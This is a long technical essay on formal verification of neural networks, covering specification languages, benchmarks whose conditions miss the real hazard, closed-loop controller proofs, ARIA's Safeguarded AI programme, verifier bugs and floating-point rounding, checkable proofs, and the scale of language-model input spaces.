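Boetius and colleagues report a case in which changing the input distribution changed the verdict. An older benchmark contains three small networks that predict high incomes, and the task is to prove that the rate of positive predictions for one sex is at least 85% of the rate for the other. The benchmark's distributions allow negative ages, and under them the program proved all three networks fair. When the researchers restricted the inputs to realistic values, the largest network was unfair under two of the three distributions. They recommend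 that experts in the application construct the distribution instead of fitting it to the network's own training data, and suggest that an auditor could even choose it adversarially.

Whether a box is safe depends only on the network, so if the input distribution changes, an engineer can keep the list of boxes and just add up their probabilities again. For the two-ReLU network, the first cut proves that failures occur only where x₁ is above 0.999999, whatever the distribution. A simple check could reject those readings, and Marzari and colleagues give this kind of shielding as one reason to map out where a network fails. With the stuck sensor, the check would reject 1% of all inputs, and the system would need a safe fallback for them.

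## Stating the catastrophe formally

A proof rules out a catastrophe only if every catastrophic output violates the condition ψ. For a verifier to check ψ, it must be a formula about numbers, so ψ cannot be a statement like "the car drives safely."

### What VNN-LIB can express

Verifiers read specifications in a standard language, VNN-LIB, which the annual competition has used since its second year. A VNN-LIB file describes the counterexample to look for. To check that z never reaches 2.5 in the two-ReLU network, an engineer writes

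−1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1, −1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1, z ≥ 2.5,

and the verifier looks for inputs that make every condition true. If there are none, the property holds. This allows a nasty kind of mistake. Anyone who swaps the limits on x₁ and writes 1 ≤ x₁ ≤ −1 has described an empty region, and the verifier will then correctly "prove" any property at all.

*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) lists several faults in the first version of VNN-LIB. It had no formal grammar, so different verifiers accepted incompatible variants. It also allowed only one network per specification, so to verify a relation between two networks, engineers had to merge them into a single file that was not one they deployed.

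Version 2.0 allows several networks, or several copies of the same one. Suppose f sets a car's braking force from the distance d to an obstacle and the car's speed v, and should never brake more gently for a nearer obstacle. The engineer declares two copies of f and asks for inputs with

d ≤ d′, v = v′, f(d, v) < f(d′, v′).

If no such inputs exist, the property holds throughout the region, and proving this doesn't require knowing the right braking force for any situation. Ladner and colleagues also count nonlinear relations among the new version's advances. For instance, if the network chooses a deceleration a, the car can stop in time when v² ≤ 2ad, so any input with v² > 2ad is a counterexample.

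The formulas can contain only addition, subtraction, multiplication, comparisons, and conditions joined with "and" or "or". One benchmark about power grids needs sines and cosines, so its designers built them into the network. Each query can only check whether inputs of a certain kind exist. It can't express "in every situation there is some manoeuvre that avoids a collision", because that statement has a "there is" inside an "every".

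All 24 regular benchmarks in the 2026 competition came in a version 2.0 form, and four of the six extended ones came only in that form. Roy and colleagues also used Agda, a language for machine-checked mathematics, to define the exact meaning of every query. Two verifiers should therefore no longer interpret the same specification differently, but the specification can still be the wrong one.

### Physical quantities

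Catastrophes are easiest to specify when engineers already describe them with measurements. In the power-grid benchmark, a network predicts how to run a grid for a given demand. The conditions to verify are that the power entering and leaving each node balances and that lines, generators and voltages stay within their limits, so a proof is directly about overloads.

The specification's weak point is its tolerance for small violations, which it allows because some of the constraints are hard for a network to meet. The benchmark's designers adjusted this tolerance by checking whether a standard attack could easily exceed it. That is a sensible way to make a benchmark difficult, but an overload within the tolerance might still trip a real power line.

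The aerospace company Collins proposed a benchmark in which networks estimate how long an aircraft component will last. One kind of property requires the estimate to fall within an expected range whenever the sensor readings fall within certain ranges. If the expected range is 50 to 200 hours, an estimate of 180 hours satisfies the property even for a bearing that will fail after 60. The readings don't determine the true remaining life, so no property defined only on readings and estimates can fully capture it.

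In another benchmark, a network steers an aircraft along a taxiway. The specification requires the network's output to stay within a margin of a simple linear formula that approximates it. A network that steers the aircraft onto the grass still satisfies this specification if the formula approximates it well. The specification suits the designers, who wanted to check their approximation, but someone who heard only that the taxiing controller had been "verified" would wrongly conclude that it keeps the aircraft on the taxiway.

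### Every image of a pedestrian

No formula specifies which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian, so researchers usually verify local robustness around images that people have labelled instead. A network can be robust around every image in a test set and still miss a pedestrian whose pose or clothing is unlike any in the set. It can also be robust around an image while missing the pedestrian in it and in every nearby image.

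The competition includes a small object detector that draws boxes around the objects it finds. The detector passes if, under every permitted change to the image, at least one box still identifies the original object with enough confidence. This condition doesn't forbid extra boxes, so a detector could satisfy it and still report a pedestrian on an empty motorway, making the car brake hard in front of a lorry.

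Changing pixels independently is also a poor description of how images vary in practice. In the MetaRoom benchmark, the changes come from moving a camera. A detailed 3D scan of a room is used to find the lowest and highest value each pixel takes as the camera moves, and the verifier has to show that the classification never changes within those limits. Each movement is tiny, for example 0.00001 metres in either direction. Covering one metre of travel in a straight line would take 50,000 ranges of that size, and covering camera rotations or changes to the room would take more.

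A generative model can describe larger changes. Ladner and colleagues include a benchmark in which one network draws a road scene with a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The combined network has only five inputs: the distance and four numbers that control the surroundings. The verifier checks that the estimate stays close to the requested distance for every input in a small range. This covers pictures that differ in too many ways to list by hand.

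But the proof now covers only the road scenes the generator can produce. If its training images included no overturned lorries, it probably can't produce one, and the proof doesn't cover that case. The two networks can also have matching errors. If the generator draws a vehicle at 10 metres when the input specifies 20, and the second network estimates 20, the specification holds although the estimate is wrong by a factor of two. Another benchmark uses a generator to slant handwritten digits, and requires a classifier to recognise every slanted version. The generator may distort a digit so much that the required answer is wrong.

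### Harmful advice

Text is harder still, because a small change in wording can reverse its meaning. The safeNLP benchmark has two classifiers for sentences that users might send to a chatbot. One deals with medical questions, and the other with questions about whether the user is talking to a robot. A language model called Sentence-BERT turns each sentence into a list of numbers for the classifier.

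For each sentence that the classifier should recognise, the benchmark's designers generated variations with misspellings, changed words or a new phrasing. They then took the smallest box that contains the numbers that represent them all. The verifier has to prove that the classifier recognises every point in the box. The box may miss a user's phrasing or include a sentence with a different meaning. The designers suggest using such classifiers as filters for larger systems. Even a perfect filter doesn't control what the chatbot then answers, so the chatbot could still recommend a fatal dose if every one of these proofs succeeded.

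A specification that covers the network's answer needs an oracle, a fixed program that labels a finished answer acceptable or unacceptable. Nobody has a formula for harmful medical advice, so in practice the oracle is itself a trained model. The condition "the oracle accepts the answer" is exact, but every harmful answer that the oracle wrongly accepts also satisfies it. If such mistakes are rare, finding them is as hard as finding rare failures in the original network.

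### From outputs to consequences

Even a correct condition on a single output may not capture the catastrophe. Each ACAS Xu property is about a single advisory, but whether the aircraft collide depends on a series of advisories and on how both aircraft move between them. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) therefore argues that a safety guarantee has to include the dynamics of the whole system.

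Closed-loop verification does this by placing the network inside a mathematical model of what it controls. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, write one time step as

x_(t+1) = x_t + (F(x_t) + B u(x_t) + ε) δ.

Here x_t is the state of the system, such as the positions and speeds of two aircraft, and u(x_t) is the network's output. F describes how the state changes by itself, B describes how the network's output affects it, and δ is the length of the step. The disturbance ε can be anything in a stated set. The verifier begins with a set of starting states and computes, for each later step, a set that contains every state the system could be in. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the system avoids the catastrophe for all the steps the calculation covers. A specification can also require every trajectory to reach a goal.

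Small errors in these sets feed back into the next step. Suppose the state is a single number p between −1 and 1, the controller outputs −½p, and the next state is the sum of the two. The true range halves at every step, so after ten steps p is within 0.001 of zero. A verifier that bounds p and the controller's output separately adds ±1 and ±½ to get a range of ±1.5 after the first step. After ten steps its range is about ±58. Akinwande and colleagues avoid this by treating all the time steps as one graph that records how each quantity depends on earlier ones, and applying branch and bound to it. They still describe scale as the main obstacle.

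### What closed-loop verifiers can prove

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual friendly competition for closed-loop verification, in which four tools tried 12 benchmarks in 2026. No controller had more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers, so the controllers were far smaller than the largest networks that verifiers can analyse outside a closed loop.

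In one benchmark, a network with five layers of 20 neurons controls a car that follows another. The cars start 79 to 100 metres apart at about motorway speed, and the front car brakes at roughly 2 metres per second squared. The gap must stay above 10 metres plus the distance the following car travels in 1.4 seconds. All four tools proved that it does so for the first five seconds, each with at most about three seconds of computation. This property is much closer to "no crash" than any condition on a single output. But the proof doesn't cover what happens after five seconds, or a front car that brakes four times as hard.

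The verdict can also depend on how the system is modeled. Three tools proved that a controller brings a pendulum into a required range of angles within half a second and keeps it there until the one-second mark. The fourth, immrax, checked the same network against the same condition and found a violation, because it assumes that the network adjusts the torque continuously instead of every 0.05 seconds. Each answer can be correct for its own model.

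VerticalCAS, a simplified relative of ACAS Xu, advises a pilot to climb or descend. In the benchmark, the other aircraft is about 130 feet below, the pilot's own aircraft is descending, and the two will meet horizontally in 25 seconds. The pilot may respond to each advisory with any of several accelerations. Tools that couldn't handle every combination could use one of two fixed rules for choosing the acceleration. CORA and CROWN-Reach used both rules and agreed with each other on every result.

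| Initial descent, feet per second | Pilot always takes the middle acceleration | Pilot always takes the one that brings the aircraft closer |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | Proved | Proved |
| 22.5 | Proved | Violated |
| 25.5 | Violated | Violated |
| 28.5 | Violated | Violated |

The second rule may not produce the worst case. A choice that brings the aircraft closer now can change the advice that follows, so another sequence of choices might end up worse.

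A bigger problem is that the benchmark's condition doesn't describe a near-collision, despite its name. Two aircraft are in a near-collision when they are within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. The benchmark checks only the vertical distance, and only for the first ten seconds, when the aircraft are still at least 15 seconds from meeting. So a violation isn't yet a near-collision, and a proof doesn't cover the moment when the aircraft pass each other. The specification is still precise and works well for comparing tools.

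Some small systems are also still too hard to verify in full. A spacecraft-docking benchmark has only four state variables, and its speed limit falls as the spacecraft approaches its target. Simulations look stable, but the sets CORA computes grow until they are useless, and no tool has solved the full problem. JuliaReach could prove the property after halving the range of initial speeds. A controller that balances a pole on a cart acts every 0.02 seconds, so it runs the network 500 times in ten seconds. Only CORA proved anything about it, after shrinking the starting ranges to 40% of their size.

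Training can greatly affect how hard a controller is to verify, as it does for image classifiers. CORA took 412 seconds to verify a conventionally trained navigation controller and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on sets of states instead of single points.

### Certificates with no time limit

Most of the competition's proofs cover ten seconds or less. A safety certificate can remove the time limit. It is a function, often a neural network, that marks some of a system's states as safe. The verifier checks two properties:

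1. Every marked state satisfies the safety constraint.
2. From every marked state, the system's next state is also marked.

If both hold, a system that starts in a marked state stays safe however long it runs. In the example with p, we can mark every state between −1 and 1. The next state is ½p, which is also in that range, so one check covers any number of steps.

The cersyve benchmark applies this to control tasks with two to six state variables. Its input region is the whole bounded state space, whereas most benchmarks use small regions around chosen examples. The 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues describe included 12 of these questions. *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, reports verified certificates for all nine of its tasks.

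A certificate that marks no states at all passes both checks, so someone also has to confirm that it marks the states in which the system will operate. The method in *Scalable Synthesis* includes a training step to enlarge the marked set. The checks also use a model of the system, which may differ from the real machine. *Scalable Synthesis* concludes that real-world use would require the verifier to allow for errors in the neural networks that approximate a system's dynamics. The drone benchmark from the same competition has this problem too, because its designers replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small ReLU network.

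### ACAS Xu in the loop

Three years after Katz and colleagues verified properties of the ACAS Xu networks, *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) noted that no one had yet proved that the networks prevent collisions from every starting position. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) then studied the closed loop by working backward from collisions, approximating the system by rounding its state to a grid.

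They found the system unsafe even under assumptions that favoured it: perfect sensors, an aircraft that followed all advice instantly and manoeuvred ideally, and an intruder that flew in a straight line. This doesn't contradict the earlier proofs, because a network can satisfy every property they cover and still guide an aircraft into a collision.

The study also shows that an imperfect model can be useful. Verifying a simplified model that leaves out sensor errors and slow pilots can't prove that the real system is safe. But if the system fails even without these problems, there is little reason to trust it when they occur.

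### Can the model cover the world?

Some researchers want to extend closed-loop verification from pendulums and aircraft to the effects of advanced AI in general. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes three components: a world model that describes how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification according to the world model.

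Models of the physical world yield estimates, not guarantees. Engineers who model when a bridge will fail add safety margins and compare the results with experience. A proof can establish with certainty what happens in the model, but the real bridge may behave differently. Verification also requires knowing the present state of the system being modeled, and nobody can measure something like a human body in enough detail. For a chatbot, it isn't even clear what to model, since the harm a misleading answer does depends on who reads it and where they repeat it.

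Hatfield-Dodds (2024) makes a related argument in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He maintains Hypothesis, a widely used tool for testing software with random inputs, and says he favours formal verification as one approach among several. He objects that the designers of a world model still have to convince others that it matches reality, and he would rather they spent that effort asking directly what could go wrong and why. He also considers even neural networks with a few billion parameters far too large for verifiers.

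Hatfield-Dodds's sharpest example is Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro's proposal that DNA synthesis machines should have to prove that the DNA they make is safe for humans. He says this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because biologists don't know what much of the genetic material already in the human body does.

One response is to require something narrower, such as that a machine will not make any sequence on a list of known pathogens. This is a condition on strings of letters, so engineers could prove that the machine's software satisfies it without simulating a cell. The proof would be worth having, but the machine could still make a new pathogen that isn't on the list. The narrower proof is feasible because it doesn't require a general definition of a pathogen, which nobody knows how to write.

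A second reply is that a world model can be inexact if it allows for everything that might happen. In the equation for one time step, the real system may differ from F as long as the difference stays within the permitted disturbances ε. An engineer who doesn't know how hard the car in front will brake can let its deceleration range from zero to the physical maximum. The proof gets harder because the computed sets grow, but a successful proof holds for every deceleration in that range.

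This answers the claim that proofs about the physical world are impossible in principle, but such proofs still need evidence for their limits on ε. Suppose engineers compare a model with a million independent time steps of real data and never see a disturbance outside the permitted set. By the 3/n rule, such disturbances could still occur as often as three times in a million steps, or about once every nine hours for a controller that acts ten times a second. A claim of one failure in a billion needs limits based on something stronger than observation, such as a physical limit on how much force a motor can produce. This may be possible for a motor, but nobody has suggested what such a limit would be for the way millions of people respond to a chatbot.

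In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a British research programme, Ammann accepts that trust ends up resting on the specifications and the assumptions around them, and treats this as a reason to make them easier to audit. She adds that people can't check every step of an enormous proof, but a small program can, which leaves people free to concentrate on the specification, using tools that search for edge cases and hidden assumptions. This is a fair answer to the complaint that a world model only moves the problem, provided the model is small enough for people to understand.

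Ammann also proposes checking the model while the system runs. A monitor compares incoming observations with what the model allows, and a backup controller can take over when they disagree. This helps if the disagreement appears before the damage and the backup is safe in a situation the model doesn't cover. An aircraft drifting off its predicted path gives some warning, but a chatbot may give a persuasive, dangerous answer without any.

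Her thesis also allows for uncertainty. A specification might limit the probability of a harmful outcome, compared with what would happen if the system did nothing. The models may also include uncertainty that nobody can assign a probability to. This brings the two sides closer, since the critics object mainly to the word "guarantee". They would probably still ask how anyone could justify a very low limit.

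### The Safeguarded AI programme

Dalrymple designed the programme, which belongs to ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, and has £59 million of funding. Its original aim in early 2024 was to show that frontier AI could work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks those guarantees. It has since moved away from that aim.

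In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the agency cancelled the programme's £18 million machine learning part because general AI models were improving faster than he had expected. He thought they would soon have most of the abilities that a specialised team would have developed with the money. The money went instead to tools for writing and checking formal models and proofs. Ammann's thesis adds that international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

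The agency also dropped a planned second round of funding for applications that control physical systems, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. The original plan had assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, and that turned out to be wrong. Existing projects could run to their scheduled end, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains whose team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry. Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser.

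The programme's main application is now cybersecurity, where specifications are much easier to write. A program's behaviour follows from its code and the rules of its programming language, so a property such as "never reads outside its own memory" can be stated without modelling weather, bodies or drivers. Ammann points to an earlier American programme, HACMS, whose formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a helicopter with people on board. Control of power grids and medical devices remains a later goal, but the current programme is due to end in late 2027.

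By December 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page was inviting proposals for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, written largely with the help of AI. Applicants must state the threats and assumptions under which their proofs hold. A separate team will then attack each finished system, and a successful attack on a correctly proved component would mean that the specification or the assumptions were incomplete.

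## When a proof does not hold of the running system

The proofs described so far are about a network as a mathematical function. The deployed system runs a floating-point program that only approximates this function, and the verifier is a program too. The verifier may have a bug, or it may round a bound it computes to the wrong side of the threshold. Even if its proof is correct for the mathematical function, the deployed code also rounds and may give a different output.

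### Bugs in the verifier

In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported a proof for every question in the vision transformer benchmark. No participant had a counterexample, so at first nothing contradicted these results. They later turned out to be unsound because of a problem in how Marabou used an external solver. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) recounts this case and describes how to expose such errors by testing verifiers on networks with counterexamples that only the testers know about.

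Zhou and colleagues trained small classifiers to get certain chosen points wrong but resist attacks everywhere else nearby. They kept the error at the chosen points tiny, because a larger error would create a slope that an attack could follow. They then ran a strong attack, with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each, and a second set of attacks, and discarded every planted counterexample that these found. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks. In the two networks they examined closely, moving a planted point by less than 0.001 on average was enough to correct the classification.

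When splitting on neurons, α,β-CROWN and another verifier, NeuralSAT, each wrongly certified ten properties that had a planted counterexample. The 2023 version of Marabou did so 29 times. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou made no such errors, but neither could read the vision transformers.

All ten errors came from one bug in auto_LiRPA, the software library that both verifiers use to compute their limits. The bug affected average pooling, a layer that slides a window across an image and averages the values inside it. The library assumed that each window starts where the previous one ends, so it gave wrong limits, without any warning, when windows overlapped. Its developers fixed the bug after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases. The cause of Marabou's errors is still unknown, though its developers suspect the connection to the optimiser Gurobi.

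Two verifiers that agree can therefore both be wrong, much like the separately written programs that failed together in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

The vision transformer benchmark may still fail to reveal unsound verifiers, as its designers warn. In 2026 a verifier called ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT may be right every time, but nobody has a counterexample for any of the 200, so a false proof could go undetected.

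### What the competition counts as wrong

Ladner and colleagues list the answers that the organisers penalised in the regular track of the 2026 competition.

| Program | Penalised answers | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 of the 24 benchmarks |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 in safeNLP, 8 in SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 in safeNLP, 4 elsewhere |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
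| ACT | 10 | 7 in a benchmark of slanted digits, 3 in ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 2 | cGAN |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

The count mixes two kinds of mistake. A program may return "proved" when another program has a valid counterexample, which is the dangerous kind. Or it may return "violated" without a counterexample, or with one that fails the organisers' check. Agate's developer reports that a last-minute bug corrupted its counterexamples, which probably explains most of the 955. α,β-CROWN's single penalty was on a question for which no program produced an accepted counterexample. Nothing could have refuted a proof there, so the penalty was almost certainly for a rejected counterexample. The totals for NeuralSAT and nnenum don't show how many of their mistakes were false proofs.

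The count also misses false proofs that no other program refuted. SobolBox could produce such proofs, because it samples a network's outputs, searches for the extremes, and answers "proved" if none of the values it finds breaks the condition. Its developer calls these answers unsound. The competition still credited it with 204 proofs, including nine in the cGAN benchmark, where no other program proved more than eight.

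Two benchmarks deal with this more directly. The answers in SAT ReLU are known in advance, and four programs, including α,β-CROWN, got all 100 right. SoundnessBench is now also a competition benchmark. Kaulen and colleagues explain that every question in the 2025 edition had a counterexample, so any answer of "proved" pointed to a bug. The 2026 edition mixes true and false properties, so developers can't assume that every property is false. Five programs proved the same 14 properties. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 45 of the other 46, while PyRAT found seven and CORA none.

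The organisers also tightened their check on counterexamples. Earlier competitions allowed small numerical violations of the specification, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. Suppose the property is that z in the two-ReLU network never reaches 2.00005. This is true because the maximum of z is 2, but with a tolerance of 0.0001, the input (1, 0) would pass as a counterexample.

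Under the new rule, the input must lie exactly inside the region. The organisers run it through one fixed version of a standard program and compare the output with the original condition. If the output misses the condition by at most 0.0001, the answer still earns full points, but it no longer counts as evidence against a program that returned "proved". Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, because the standard program also rounds.

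### Rounding inside the verifier

Single precision, a common format for running networks, has 24 significant binary digits. The next number it can represent above 1 is 1 + 2^-23. If a verifier's upper bound on some output should be 1 + 2^-25, rounding to the nearest representable number turns it into exactly 1. A verifier checking that the output never exceeds 1 would then report the property as proved, even though the correct bound doesn't prove it.

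The usual remedy is to round outward, with upper limits rounded up and lower limits rounded down. The verifier in this example would then get 1 + 2^-23 and return "unknown". Outward rounding loosens the limits slightly at every step, but they stay valid despite rounding errors. PyRAT's developers say that it is sound in this sense when it runs on an ordinary processor. Exact fractions also work but are slow.

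### Rounding in the network itself

Even a verifier that calculates perfectly may be describing the wrong object. Consider the sum

2^24 + 1 − 2^24.

The exact value of 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 is 1, and double precision, which has 53 binary digits, gives 1. Single precision has only 24 digits, and 2^24 + 1 needs 25, so the computer rounds it to 2^24 and the result is 0. Reordering the sum as 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 gives 1 in single precision. If a car brakes only when the output is above zero, the order of addition can determine whether it brakes.

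Each neuron in a large network adds up thousands of products. Graphics processors divide such sums among many small processors, and the order of addition can vary with the hardware and software, and even between runs. So on a real machine, the same network can give slightly different outputs for the same input. *No Soundness in the Real World* proves that a verifier can be sound for the mathematical model without being sound for the deployed network.

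How often does this matter for ordinary networks? Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested it on a fast kind of robustness check. The check takes the margin m by which the winning class beats another class, and a number L that limits how much this margin can change per unit of distance. If

m > Lε,

no change of size ε or less can let the other class win. With m = 3, L = 5 and ε = 0.3, for example, the margin can fall by at most 1.5, so the classification is safe.

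Murray used a version of this check that other researchers had formally verified and that calculates in exact fractions, so it had neither of the first two kinds of error. It still issued false certificates for networks running in single precision. For three image classifiers, he found pairs of inputs that the running network classified differently, even though the check had certified that they would get the same class.

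The distances in these pairs ranged from about 4 × 10^-8 to 2 × 10^-6. When the networks ran in half precision, which uses 16 bits per number, the distances grew to between 4 × 10^-4 and 9 × 10^-3, thousands of times larger. At the distances people use to judge these classifiers, 0.141 to 0.3, a search around the certified test images found no false certificates. Rounding errors in normal networks are small, and most images pass the check by a wide margin.

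But the check doesn't measure the size of the rounding errors, so it can't show whether they are harmless in a given network. Murray altered the weights of the digit classifier to magnify the errors, which left its accuracy almost unchanged at 98.33%. The check certified 9,549 test images, but for 24 of them he found a nearby image that the network classified differently. With an altered classifier of colour photographs, he found such images for 370 of the certified images, or 7.9%.

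He solves this by requiring the margin to exceed Lε by enough to cover the rounding error at the original input and at every input within distance ε of it. The new check rejected every certificate that he had refuted. It reduced certified accuracy only slightly, except on the colour photographs, where measuring the network's rounding errors before deployment recovered most of the loss. ERAN, an older verifier that allows for rounding, lost most of its certificates on most of the networks.

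Murray proved his theory in Rocq, a language in which a computer checks each step, but he ran a separate, unverified Python program. The proof also assumes a standard kind of rounding, so hardware that rounds differently would need a different analysis. Engineers can also stop the order of addition from affecting the result by running the network in integer arithmetic, provided no sum overflows. The verification must then cover that integer network.

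### How much a verdict is worth

Call a proof valid if its reasoning is correct and its conclusion holds of the running system. Then

P(failure) ≤ P(failure, given a valid proof) + P(the proof is invalid).

If the specification captures the catastrophe and every input lies in the region, the first term is zero and only the second remains. This is Littlewood and Rushby's bound again, with doubt about whether the system is perfect reduced to doubt about the proof.

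If a verifier gives one false proof in 3,000, the second term is about 3 × 10^-4, more than 300,000 times the aviation target of 10^-9. α,β-CROWN has no known false proof among its 1,982 in the 2026 competition, but by the 3/n rule this supports only an error rate below about 0.15%. Supporting 10^-9 in the same way would take three billion proofs, all known to be correct, which is as many as the tests that verification was supposed to replace.

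A verifier's average error rate may also be a poor guide to its reliability on a particular network. Before auto_LiRPA's developers fixed its handling of overlapping average pooling, a verifier built on it could be very reliable on most networks but unreliable on any network that used such pooling. Similarly, the failure rate of Bishop's program depended on which branch the inputs took.

The bound is pessimistic in assuming that the system always fails when the proof is invalid, and testing can tighten it. If the running system also passes ten million realistic tests, its failure rate is probably below three in ten million even if the proof is invalid. Multiplying this by the one in 3,000 chance of an invalid proof gives 10^-10. So a fairly reliable verifier and a feasible number of tests could together support a claim that neither could support alone.

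I'd expect most of the argument about such a calculation to be over its inputs.

 

If testing can establish only about 10^-4, which is Rushby's practical limit, the product is about 3 × 10^-8. That is thirty times too high, and to meet the target the proof would have to be wrong in fewer than one in 100,000 cases. The result also averages over the possibilities that the proof is right and that it is wrong, so even a low figure can include a small chance that every aircraft in the fleet has the same flaw, which a regulator may not accept.

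Littlewood and Rushby use the same multiplication for systems with two channels, a complicated one with a measured failure rate and a simple one that is probably perfect. If the system fails only when both channels fail, its failure probability is at most the complicated channel's failure rate times the probability that the simple channel is imperfect. A neural network with a small, verified safety monitor could fit this pattern.

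### Proofs that a small program can check

A better way to reduce the doubt is to check the verifier's proof instead of relying on the verifier. In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) changed Marabou to produce a proof that a much simpler program can check.

The proof has the shape of the verifier's search. Each branching point records a split on a ReLU, and each case at the end has a short list of numbers showing that it contains no counterexample. Take the two-ReLU network and the claim that z never reaches 2.5. In the case where both ReLUs are on, a counterexample would have to satisfy

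h₁ = x₁ + x₂, h₂ = x₁ − x₂, z = h₁ + h₂, x₁ ≤ 1, z ≥ 2.5.

Adding the three equations gives z = 2x₁. Adding twice the inequality x₁ ≤ 1 gives z ≤ 2, which contradicts z ≥ 2.5. The list for this case is the multipliers 1, 1, 1 and 2. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution. Finding them may take a long search, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition, which a checker can do in exact fractions. The checker also confirms that the splits leave out no case.

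On ACAS Xu, Isac and colleagues found that writing the proofs slowed verification by 5.7% on average, and that checking a proof was usually much faster than finding it. Their method succeeded in almost all cases. It works for ReLUs and other piecewise-linear functions, but they left smooth functions for future work.

The main obstacle is the size of the proof. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that a proof grows with the number of splits, which can be exponential in the number of neurons, and that storing it may take a lot of memory even for a small network. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, β-CROWN needed about 510,000 branches per property, which would give roughly 255,000 final cases. If each case needed a thousand eight-byte multipliers, the proof would take up about two gigabytes. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*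 (2025) is about making proofs smaller.

The checker might have bugs too, but it is small enough to verify. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) uses the proof assistant Imandra to verify a checker for Marabou's proofs. This included proving in Imandra the version of Farkas' lemma that the checker's central step relies on, rather than assuming it.

A checked proof still applies only to the equations the checker receives. If the verifier translates the network into the wrong equations, the checker will accept a correct proof about a different network. The checker can catch an error like the one with average pooling only if it reads the network file itself. Unless the equations include rounding, the proof covers only exact real-number arithmetic.

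### A verifier written by AI

Vibecheck, the verifier written with Claude Code, came second in the 2026 competition, close behind α,β-CROWN. Its developers, Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak, mostly used Claude Opus 4.8 and describe the program as "vibe-coded", meaning produced by directing an AI instead of writing the code oneself. In the regular track, Vibecheck reported 1,947 proofs and 1,161 counterexamples and received no penalties. It answered all 100 SAT ReLU questions correctly and found 39 of the hidden counterexamples in SoundnessBench.

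On this evidence, vibecheck is at least as trustworthy as several verifiers that people have developed for years. But this kind of evidence can't support a probability as low as 10^-9. The competition's benchmarks are mostly public, so developers and their AI tools can fix the errors that show up there, while errors on other kinds of network may remain. One traditional reason to trust a verifier is that its developers have read the code carefully, and that reason is weaker for vibecheck because an AI wrote the code in two months.

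If vibecheck produced proofs for a separate checker, a bug in vibecheck could make it slow or leave it without an answer, but couldn't make the checker accept a false proof. Murray's work already follows this pattern in part. He used AI to develop his Rocq proofs and had Rocq check them, so he could concentrate on whether the definitions, assumptions and final theorems matched what he meant.

Competition verifiers don't yet have to supply a proof with every answer of "proved". Ladner and colleagues call requiring one a longer-term goal, and cite the work of Isac and colleagues and *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (2026) by Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer. Two of those three make up the NeuralSAT team.

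## How much of a language model's input space a verified region covers

A proof rules out a failure in use only if every input the network receives lies in the verified region. This is fairly easy to ensure for ACAS Xu, because the network has five inputs with physical limits, and an engineer can choose ranges that include every possible sensor reading. It is harder for a language model, which accepts almost any text.

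A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) describes each run of the model as taking such a sequence and returning a probability for every token that could come next. The system draws one of these tokens, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, until it draws a token that marks the end of the answer. The context is the longest sequence the model can take. The model's first layer replaces each token with a list of numbers, its embedding, and everything after that is arithmetic on those numbers.

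Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and a prompt has 100 of them, about a paragraph. Each position can hold any of 10^5 tokens, so there are

(10^5)^100 = 10^500

possible prompts. For a context of 128,000 tokens the count is 10^640,000. These sets are finite, so a computer could in principle settle any property by running the model on every prompt. But if 10^18 computers had each tried 10^18 prompts a second since the Big Bang, they would have covered fewer than 10^54 of the 100-token prompts. Most of the rest are gibberish, which doesn't help much: if only ten tokens made sense at each position, 10^100 prompts would remain.

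A large number of inputs doesn't make a proof impossible. The braking network had infinitely many inputs, and a line of algebra proved the result for a whole region of them. For a language model, a verifier would likewise need bounds that hold for enormous numbers of prompts at once.

### The complexity of verifying transformers

*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies a very simple version of the problem, which is whether any text makes a given transformer encoder output 1. An encoder reads a text and returns a verdict instead of writing an answer. If 1 stands for the catastrophe, a proof that no text produces it is a proof of safety for every text. If texts can have any length and the arithmetic is exact, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no program can answer it correctly for every encoder.

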